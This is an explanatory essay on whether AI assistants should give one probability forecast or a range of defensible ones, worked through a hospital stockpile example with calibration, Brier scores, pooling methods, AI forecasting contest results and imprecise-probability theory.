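# Whether AI assistants should report one forecast or a spread of defensible ones

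## The choice between one forecast and several

A probability forecast states how likely something is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. People ask AI assistants, which are conversational programs built on large language models, for such forecasts, and on many important questions informed people disagree about the number. The assistant can respond with a single forecast or a spread. A single forecast gives one probability for an event, or one probability distribution for a quantity such as a price. A spread presents several forecasts as defensible, either as a range of probabilities or as a set of scenarios with their assumptions. Weather forecasters, central banks and science advisers faced this choice long before language models existed, and much of the thinking about it comes from them.

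Suppose a hospital can buy a stockpile of drugs and protective equipment for $1 million. An outbreak within the year would cost the hospital $10 million without the stockpile and nothing further with it. If the probability of an outbreak is p, going without the stockpile costs an average of 10p million dollars, so buying it costs less on average when p is above 10%. Many decisions have a similar threshold. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked participants to decide on which nights the Red Cross should send blankets to alpaca farms in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night and a freezing night without them costs $5,000, so the threshold is 20%.

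Three defensible analyses of the hospital's risk exist. One team counted past outbreaks in the region, assumed that next year will resemble the past, and got 3%. Another ran current surveillance data through a model of transmission and got 8%. A team that assumed a new strain now circulating abroad will arrive, and that existing immunity will do little against it, got 25%. An assistant that has all three to hand could answer in any of these ways:

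- "The chance of an outbreak this year is about 12%."
- "The chance is between 3% and 25%."
- "If next year resembles the historical record, 3%. If current surveillance is a good guide, 8%. If the new strain arrives and escapes existing immunity, 25%."

The 12% is the average of the three estimates and favours buying, but the middle estimate, 8%, favours keeping the money. So the method of pooling (combining several forecasts into one) can decide the purchase without the hospital knowing that a choice of method was made.

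### What one probability means, and how to check it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the standard view that a 12% chance of an outbreak describes a degree of belief, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects the event. Degrees of belief must follow rules of consistency, so anyone who gives an outbreak 12% has to give its absence 88%.

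In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability is the output of a method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with her gene mutation. Doctors who sorted their patients by other features could have given her a different figure. On this account, the hospital's three teams disagree because they used three methods, not because they misread one true probability with varying skill. Choosing between their forecasts therefore depends on which method has earned trust.

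Judging whether a forecaster is calibrated requires a long record of outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Höltgen's slightly more general definition requires the probabilities over some set of events to sum to the number of those events that occurred. If forecasts are calibrated at every level, a person who repeatedly faces the same stakes and acts whenever the forecast exceeds the break-even threshold will do at least as well in total as with any other threshold.

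The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the assistant gives a 12% chance of an outbreak and none occurs, it scores 0.12² = 0.0144. If an outbreak does occur, it scores 0.88² = 0.7744. An assistant that believes the chance is 12% therefore expects to score 0.88 × 0.0144 + 0.12 × 0.7744 = 0.1056 if it reports that number. Reporting 3% instead would raise its expected score to 0.1137, and reporting any other number besides 12% would raise it too. A score that rewards honest reporting like this is called a proper scoring rule.

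Calibration alone is an easy standard to meet. If eight of a hundred hospitals with the same stakes will have an outbreak, a forecaster who gives every hospital the 8% base rate is perfectly calibrated. No hospital buys, and together they lose $80 million. A better-informed forecaster might give 30% to twenty hospitals, six of which have outbreaks, and 2.5% to the other eighty, two of which do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but twenty hospitals buy, and the total cost falls to $40 million.

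The Brier score picks up the difference. Siegert, writing for meteorologists, gives the standard way of splitting it into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in the forecaster's groups depart from the overall rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Both forecasters have zero calibration error. The constant forecaster also has zero resolution and scores 0.0736, while the informed one has a resolution of 0.0121 and scores 0.0615. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows more generally that proper scores reward both calibration and better information.

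Language models can drift toward always forecasting the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting market Polymarket, without search or any context beyond the question. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, while the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Anthropic's Opus models were better calibrated on these later questions than on the older ones, with calibration error falling from 0.023 to 0.012, but their forecasts were less informative, with resolution falling from 0.048 to 0.034. Li and colleagues call the models' lead over the base rate practically marginal. That may be too harsh, since a gap of only 0.012 halved the bill for the hundred hospitals. A buyer needs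 forecasts that separate cases across the buyer's own threshold, and an average score is a poor guide to whether they do.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Two urns each hold 100 balls, some red and some black. The first holds fifty of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. A forecaster with no reason to favour either colour would give a 50% chance of drawing red from either urn, yet many people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour wins. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this example famous in 1961, and it shows two kinds of uncertainty that a single forecast does not distinguish. Chance affects the draw from both urns, but a bettor on the second also doesn't know what the urn contains, which a look inside would resolve.

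A variant with one urn shows that no single probability can capture the preference. The urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and many of them also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Write r, b and y for the three probabilities. For someone who maximises expected payoff, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, hence b > r, so both cannot hold. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that such choices are deliberate and orderly, with people acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually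 assume, and a rival explanation that bettors suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging it.

A set of probabilities represents the bettor's knowledge of the ninety marbles more naturally than a single probability does. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers use the term "credal set" for the set of probability distributions that someone treats as defensible.

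The line between chance and ignorance is not fixed, though, because much apparent randomness is ignorance that nobody has yet found a way to reduce. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the official odds, and used it in casinos.

The hospital knows less than the bettor with the second urn, who at least knows that the urn holds a hundred balls of two colours. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, supplied the standard term for the hospital's position, "deep uncertainty". It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Everyone accepts the hospital's dollar figures, so only the model and the probabilities,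 the parts that concern a forecaster, are in dispute. Such disputes can be far wider than the hospital's. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in which a group of sceptics gave 0.1% and a group of concerned experts gave 25%.

### A probability range is not a prediction interval

A probability range, such as "between 3% and 25%", gives the lowest and highest probability that a credal set assigns to one event. People can easily confuse it with a prediction interval, which is a range for a quantity and should contain the true value a stated share of the time. For example, a prediction interval for the size of an outbreak might be "between 40 and 300 patients, with 90% probability".

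One model can produce a prediction interval, so a single forecast can include an interval, however wide. The US Federal Reserve's staff have long drawn 70% intervals around their economic projections. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the staff derive them from their own past errors or from simulations with one large model of the economy. Anyone can later check whether about 70% of the outcomes fell inside these intervals. The hospital's range of 3% to 25% can't be checked this way, because the outbreak either happens or doesn't, and both results, 0% and 100%, are outside the range.

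An outcome can be unpredictable even when its probability is known exactly. In Ellsberg's first urn, the probability of drawing red is exactly 50%, so the range of defensible forecasts has zero width, but the colour of the next ball is as unpredictable as it could be.

The ends of the range "3% to 25%" are just the lowest and highest of the three estimates, two of which are below 10%. A reader who mistakes this range for a prediction interval may assume that the truth is probably near the middle, at 14%, which nobody has claimed, and buy the stockpile on that basis.

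### What speaks for each answer

The hospital has to either buy or not buy, and a single forecast is the only one of the three answers that it can compare directly with its 10% threshold. People with different stakes can also use the same forecast. In Höltgen's example, someone who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%, and a neighbour with other preferences can apply a different threshold. Single forecasts also leave a record that anyone can score, so an assistant's errors will eventually show. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has one exact probability, because someone without one could see nothing wrong in turning down two successive bets that together guarantee a profit. Finally, somebody has to weigh the three analyses, and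 an assistant that has read them all closely may do it better than a hospital manager who has only an afternoon.

One argument for a range is that the evidence may not support a single precise figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why someone who puts the probability of more than four degrees of global warming by 2080 at 0.75 should not put it at 0.75001 instead. Lohn makes a similar point with a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and the player might extrapolate from the visible faces to 1/3. A die known to have exactly two stars also gives 1/3, so a player who hears only "1/3" cannot tell which die is being used. A range can also show the hospital whether the experts' disagreement affects its decision. If the stockpile cost $200,000, the threshold would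 be 2% and all three analyses would favour buying. At $3 million it would be 30% and none would. In either case the range shows that the disagreement makes no difference, which the figure of 12% cannot show. At the actual price the range straddles the threshold, so the hospital learns that its decision depends on an unresolved disagreement and that looking into it may be worth some time and money. The hospital still does not learn what to do if the disagreement remains, and Sarma and colleagues report no consensus on how people should act on several forecasts at once.

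Scenarios also give the reasons behind each forecast. In the 2010 essay *Keep it complex*, Stirling urged science advisers to set out the reasonable interpretations side by side, each with its assumptions, and to leave decision-makers accountable for the choice. The essay's main example is 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, but together their results differed by orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would not have known this. In the hospital's case, the scenarios tie the 25% to a particular strain abroad, so the staff can question the assumptions and monitor the strain. A virologist on the staff, for example, may have good grounds for thinking that local immunity will hold. The hospital might also find a plan that it would not think of from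 a single number, such as paying a supplier for an option to buy if the strain reaches the country. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends plans of this sort, which do tolerably well across many futures and can change as news comes in, over plans that are ideal for a best estimate. The drawback is that scenarios may not include probabilities, as Adrian and colleagues find with central banks' scenarios for the economy. The hospital will want to know how likely the new strain is to arrive, and the experts may disagree about that too.

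## How an assistant produces one calibrated forecast

Any language model can give a probability within seconds, but the AI systems with the best forecasting records take several minutes because they do research first. Their makers put a general model inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a series of steps, gives it search tools and combines its answers.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes one such forecast. The blogger, Scott Alexander, asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model that each research part of a question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which cost $8 in total. Its main reason was that many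 things would all have to go right, including the development of vaccines against some 200 viruses and people's willingness to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

### From the question to a number

A forecast needs a question that someone can later settle. "Will there be an outbreak?" would have to become something like "Will the hospital admit at least 40 patients with this infection before 31 December?" *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest for bots, or automated forecasters, on the forecasting platform Metaculus. After the contest, the bots' makers named edge cases in the wording of questions as a cause of catastrophic misses.

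The assistant then researches the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. For the hospital, the sub-questions might be how often the region has had outbreaks and whether the new strain has reached a neighbouring country.

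The model then compares its findings with a base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. Metaculus prompts its own bots to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen, and then to give a probability. It also reminds them that the world mostly changes slowly, so the status quo deserves extra weight. In the hospital's case, this would move the forecast toward the 3% from the historical count. The reminder suits typical contest questions (67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved "no"), but it could mislead in a field that is changing fast.

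Any one run is partly luck, since the same prompt can lead to different lines of reasoning and different numbers. Metaculus's bots therefore answer each question five times and combine the answers. This removes only the errors that differ between runs. If each run has error variance σ² and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of n runs has error variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

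If runs have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five of them cuts the variance by 16%, and averaging a thousand cuts it by only 20%. Mixing different models helps more if their errors differ. The best open-source bot of the spring contest took the median of several companies' models and included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated little with the others'. Cassi AI also uses several models, but has another model read their reasoning and write the final forecast.

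The last step is recalibration, in which the maker compares the system's past forecasts with what happened and corrects any consistent error. If only 9% of the events it gave a 12% chance happened, its future forecasts of 12% should be changed to 9%. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots pool several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and cap it to keep it away from 0% and 100%. The cap helps because Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome, so one confident but wrong forecast can cancel the gains from many good ones.

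*FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. It is harder to tell which parts of the scaffold matter. Winning bots used 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, but careful makers may use more sources and also build better bots in other ways. Metaculus tested 33 features of the spring bots, and none had a statistically significant link with the score after correction for the number of tests. There is cleaner evidence that more reasoning helps. Metaculus ran eight models in a standard version and in one that reasoned for longer, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight cases.

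### Pooling the hospital's three estimates

Suppose the assistant finds the hospital's three analyses, which estimate 3%, 8% and 25%, and must combine them into one forecast. It could use the mean (12%) or the median, the middle value (8%). Another common choice is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the three estimates have odds of 0.031, 0.087 and 0.333. The cube root of their product is 0.096, which converts back to a probability of 0.096/1.096 = 8.8%.

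Only the mean is above the hospital's 10% threshold. The methods also respond differently when one team changes its mind:

| Pooling method | Estimates of 3%, 8%, 25% | Lowest estimate falls to 0.1% | Highest estimate rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% (buy) | 11% (buy) | 17% (buy) |
| Median | 8% (do not buy) | 8% (do not buy) | 8% (do not buy) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.8% (do not buy) | 3.0% (do not buy) | 10.8% (buy) |

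The mean is correct if exactly one of the three analyses is right and each is equally likely to be right. The median ignores how far out the extreme estimates are. This protects the hospital from one badly mistaken team, but it also discards a warning when only one team has noticed a new danger. The geometric mean of the odds depends on ratios, so a move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a move from 1% to 9%. This suits rare events, where such differences matter, but one very low estimate can pull the result down.

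Even a fixed rule for combining forecasts can give the hospital two different probabilities for the same outbreak. Metaculus takes the median of yes-or-no forecasts, but for quantities it averages the forecasters' distributions. Under this rule, the hospital would get 8% if it asked whether an outbreak will happen, but if it asked how many outbreak patients there will be, the averaged distribution would give a 12% chance of at least one.

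Recalibration can also reverse the decision. One common correction, extremising, multiplies the log odds by a factor above 1, on the theory that pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. A factor of 1.2 lowers the mean forecast from 12% to 8.4%, and the hospital no longer buys. The Metaculus bot makers disagree about whether extremising helps.

The contests suggest that a pool's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its forecasts. In spring 2026 the best bot scored −4.51 against a team of professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. Pools of two to ten of the best bots scored about −2, and larger pools did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a pool of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a pool of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus could choose its ten using their results on other questions. The hospital's three teams have no such record, so whoever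 pools their estimates must judge how much to trust each one, and a bare "12%" or "8%" doesn't show that judgement.

### The record against skilled humans

A good forecasting record would be a reason to leave such judgements to an assistant. The longest-running comparison with skilled humans is ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute. It takes "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates "dataset questions" from data series such as share prices and protest counts. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with superforecasters, people with consistently excellent results in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model on 200 questions from 2024 (p < 0.001).

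By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led the ranking, and a test of equal accuracy found no significant difference between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test that finds no difference can't prove equality, though, and the institute called the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

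Metaculus compares its bots with professionals who forecast at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus scores each question by

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened)

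If the bots had given the hospital's outbreak a 12% chance and the professionals 8%, the bots would have gained 40.5 points if it happened and lost 4.4 if it did not. The bots' average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), about what they would get by putting 70% on the actual outcome when professionals put 71% on it. A year earlier their average was −20.03, equivalent to professionals putting 70% on the actual outcome and bots 57%. In the summer contest the gap shrank again, to −0.26, and Wilson found it far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

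These scores are for teams, but a user normally consults a single system. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Most users have a general assistant rather than a specialised forecaster. In the spring contest, the best of Metaculus's own bots, which used one standard prompt, came 18th of 173. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) put general models about six months behind the specialised systems and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

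### The dispute over ForecastBench

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters' forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. AI systems have improved since then and answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

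Good Judgment also complains about AI systems copying market forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on market questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

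*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none demonstrably beat it after correction for running 527 tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because the benchmark scores forecasters against the price on the day forecasts are due but shows them a price ten days older. Still, submitting the older price would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so copying alone does not explain why Cassi's system matched them. These two came closest to beating the market, and each would have beaten it significantly if its test had been the only one run.

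The institute had already disclosed much of this. In its July post, it said that the comparison with 2024 relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The extrapolation adjusts scores for question difficulty. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. The institute told Dominus that the latest price is the right standard for the competing systems because they have search and other tools. It also publishes a ranking of models that did not see the prices. Dominus accepts the institute's claim as stated but objects to how others repeat it.

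The Metaculus contests address the complaint about the human baseline better than the institute can, because their professionals were current, worked as a team and still finished barely ahead. Good Judgment's post cited Metaculus as reporting a large human lead, but the spring and summer results have since superseded that. Humans can still beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for the market's prices (both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided at the time). Races on the same night tend to swing together, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent tests would be.

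The point about prices matters most for the hospital, because no market trades on its outbreak. The baseline models that scored 51.5 without a price lacked the leading systems' research tools, so a good assistant could probably do better. Still, ForecastBench's headline result comes partly from questions that a crowd had already forecast.

### Where the record gives little support

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. The hospital's 25% is the answer to such a question, because it assumes that the new strain arrives and escapes existing immunity. Averaging it with the other two estimates ignores that condition. Suppose the strain arrives and escapes immunity with probability q, and the chance of an outbreak is 25% if it does and 8% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 8% + 17% × q, which passes the hospital's threshold once q is above 2/17, or about 12%.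 This combines the analyses better than any of the three pooling methods, but it needs a reliable conditional forecast. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

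Causal questions are even harder. Hospitals with stockpiles might have more outbreaks than hospitals without them because high-risk hospitals are the ones that buy them. A correct conditional forecast would then predict more outbreaks at hospitals with stockpiles, even though the stockpiles didn't cause them. An assistant can try to correct for this by making many conditional forecasts that hold other factors fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to test causal forecasts in a strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed.

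Forecasts about distant events can't be scored for years. ForecastBench includes some forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its first comparison with humans was in July 2024, so even the three-year forecasts from that round can't be scored until mid-2027. For the 2040 question about respiratory infections, Alexander asked a second AI system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%. Their agreement with FutureSearch's 7% is only somewhat reassuring, because forecasters who read the same sources can make the same mistake. There may also never be an answer to check these forecasts against because, according to FutureSearch's system, the United States does not routinely count colds across its population.

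Alexander also asked both systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was too different from those the systems had forecast well. That may be right, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can make the same objection, and nobody can refute it without a record of the systems' forecasts on similar questions.

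### The 5% chance of a Millennium Problem

Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred.

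Mathematics produced the largest misses. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of this kind. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

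Within months, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems.

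Only some versions of the question would resolve "yes", though. The expert panel's wording covers both results because it includes substantial help from an AI. A question on Metaculus (2024) requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof by a mathematician working with Claude might not count. A question about who collects the prize money would still be open, because nobody has claimed it for either problem. A forecaster could have been right to give these versions very different probabilities.

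A 5% forecast of an event that happens gets a poor Brier score of 0.95² = 0.9025, compared with an expected score of 0.0475 if 5% is the right probability. The miss is some evidence that the forecasters were miscalibrated, but it is not proof, since one in twenty of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 5% will happen. Suppose the alternative is that AI events to which these forecasters assign 5% happen 30% of the time. The outcome was six times as likely under that alternative, so someone who had thought calibration ten times as likely as the alternative should now think it only 10/6, or about 1.7, times as likely.

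More misses would strengthen the case if they were independent. A calibrated forecaster who assigns 5% to each of twenty unrelated events has only about a 1.6% chance of seeing four or more of them. Misses about AI are closely related, however, because one faster trend can push benchmarks, revenue and mathematics past their forecasts at once. Lists of failed forecasts also tend to leave out the successes. Epoch AI found that a group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

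A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall but biased on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The hospital would therefore want an assistant's record on outbreaks specifically. The Metaculus contest can't provide one, because its 99 shared questions covered 17 subjects, an average of fewer than six each.

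Todd's account of the low forecasts is also relevant to how an assistant should report. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two, which neither trend would have produced.

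## How an assistant can report a range of probabilities

The hospital's 12% has the same weakness as Todd's halfway forecasts, because no team's analysis leads to it. A range avoids this by not pooling the teams' estimates, and it immediately shows that the analysts disagree.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Write P for a credal set, the set of defensible distributions that a range summarises, and p for any distribution in it. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any p in P gives to A, and the upper probability is the largest:

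lower(A) = min p(A) and upper(A) = max p(A), over all p in P

For the hospital's outbreak, the lower probability is 3% and the upper probability is 25%. In every distribution, the probabilities of an outbreak and of no outbreak add up to 100%, so lower(not A) = 1 − upper(A). The hospital's range for no outbreak is therefore 75% to 97%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one exact view. When evidence arrives, every member updates separately, and the new range runs from the lowest result to the highest. Many theorists also include every weighted average of the members' views, which leaves the range unchanged because an average can't fall outside it. A range contains less information than the set behind it because it gives only the lowest and highest views, so "3% to 25%" would look the same if the middle team had said 20%.

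Exact probabilities can also produce a range when nobody knows how two events are related. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is exactly 8% and the chance of a national mask shortage is exactly 20%. The chance of both could be anywhere from 0%, if they never coincide, to 8%, if every outbreak brings a shortage. Multiplying the two gives 1.6%, but that assumes shortages are no more likely during outbreaks, which is probably wrong because outbreaks increase demand for masks.

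### When the evidence does not settle on one number

Suppose a second hospital has much better data. An outbreak occurred in 120 of 1,000 comparable hospital-years, and nobody doubts that next year will be similar. Its single forecast is 12%, the same as the average of the first hospital's three estimates. But the first hospital's range is 3% to 25%, while the second's is only about 10% to 14%, even after allowing for chance variation in the data.

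The philosopher James Joyce describes this as a difference between the balance of evidence (which direction it points) and its weight (how much of it there is). The encyclopedia's example is a pair of coins, much like Ellsberg's two urns. One is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while the other has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. The single forecast is 50% for both, but the range is exactly 50% for the fair coin and 0% to 100% for the other, so the range distinguishes a well-founded even chance from ignorance.

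Defenders of single forecasts reply that weight is reflected in how far new evidence moves a forecast. If every bias is equally likely at the start, one head moves the forecast for the unknown coin from 50% to 67%. For a coin with fifty heads in a hundred tosses, one more head moves it only to 50.5%. This reply seems good enough for practical purposes, since an assistant could give the hospital one number and add how much a month of surveillance data might change it. According to the encyclopedia, the reply can't justify preferring a bet on the fair coin, but that matters only to people who think the preference needs justifying.

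Isaac Levi's case for ranges begins with committees whose members disagree. An average of their views does not represent the disagreement, and Levi held that the same is true for one person who finds several analyses credible. Averaging can also produce beliefs that every member rejects. Suppose one team gives each of two distant hospitals a 3% chance of an outbreak, another gives each 25%, and both teams consider the two outbreaks unrelated. The averaged forecast is 14% for each hospital and 3.2% for both, where unrelated outbreaks would give 2.0%. An outbreak at one hospital would therefore raise the forecast for the other to 23%. But an outbreak at the first hospital is also a reason to trust the team that said 25%, which weakens this objection to averaging.

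Peter Walley argues that when there is little information, even clever reasoning won't find a uniquely reasonable answer. The encyclopedia credits one version of this argument to the philosopher Jake Chandler. Suppose the hospital knows only that a patient takes between one and four days to infect the next. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes two days or less is 1/3. But the hospital could also describe the same fact as a rate of between a quarter of an infection and one infection a day. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of the same event is 2/3. Both calculations represent complete ignorance about the same quantity, so ignorance alone doesn't determine the probability.

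Miriam Schoenfield argues instead that evidence always supports an exact probability, and that people are excused from having one only because their capacity is limited. If she is right, a more capable assistant should give narrower ranges, and a perfect one should give a single exact probability. According to the encyclopedia, this explains some imprecision but not the cases where evidence is scarce or unspecific.

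Even if some evidence calls for a range, the width of the range does not measure the weight of that evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other produce a wide range, and adding a second such pair doesn't narrow it. The hospital's range is wide because its analyses conflict, though each may rest on a great deal of data.

### White's coin, and evidence that widens the range

Elga's objection to ranges concerns how people who hold them might bet, while Roger White's concerns how they learn. In White's example, you know nothing about a certain statement. Someone who knows whether it is true writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the statement facing up.

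Let x be the probability that the statement is true. The statement faces up if it is true and the coin landed heads, or if it is false and the coin landed tails. The total probability of this is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, so the probability of heads, given that the statement faces up, is (x/2)/(1/2) = x. Since x could be anything, the probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 0% to 100%, and the same happens if the denial faces up. Philosophers call this dilation. White finds it absurd, because seeing which side faces up seems to give no information about whether the coin landed heads. Also, anyone who knows that they will soon hold a range of 0% to 100%, whichever side they see, should apparently hold it already.

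Defenders usually reply in terms of the committee. A member who thinks the statement is probably true has good reason to take the toss as a sign of heads, while one who thinks it is probably false has good reason to take it as a sign of tails. Both update correctly, and their disagreement grows. The toss is irrelevant only to a member who gives the statement a probability of exactly 50%. Defenders add that the two possible outcomes lead to different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both. *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, by the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, examines two ways to avoid or limit the effect: changing the rule for updating or excluding the credal sets that allow it.

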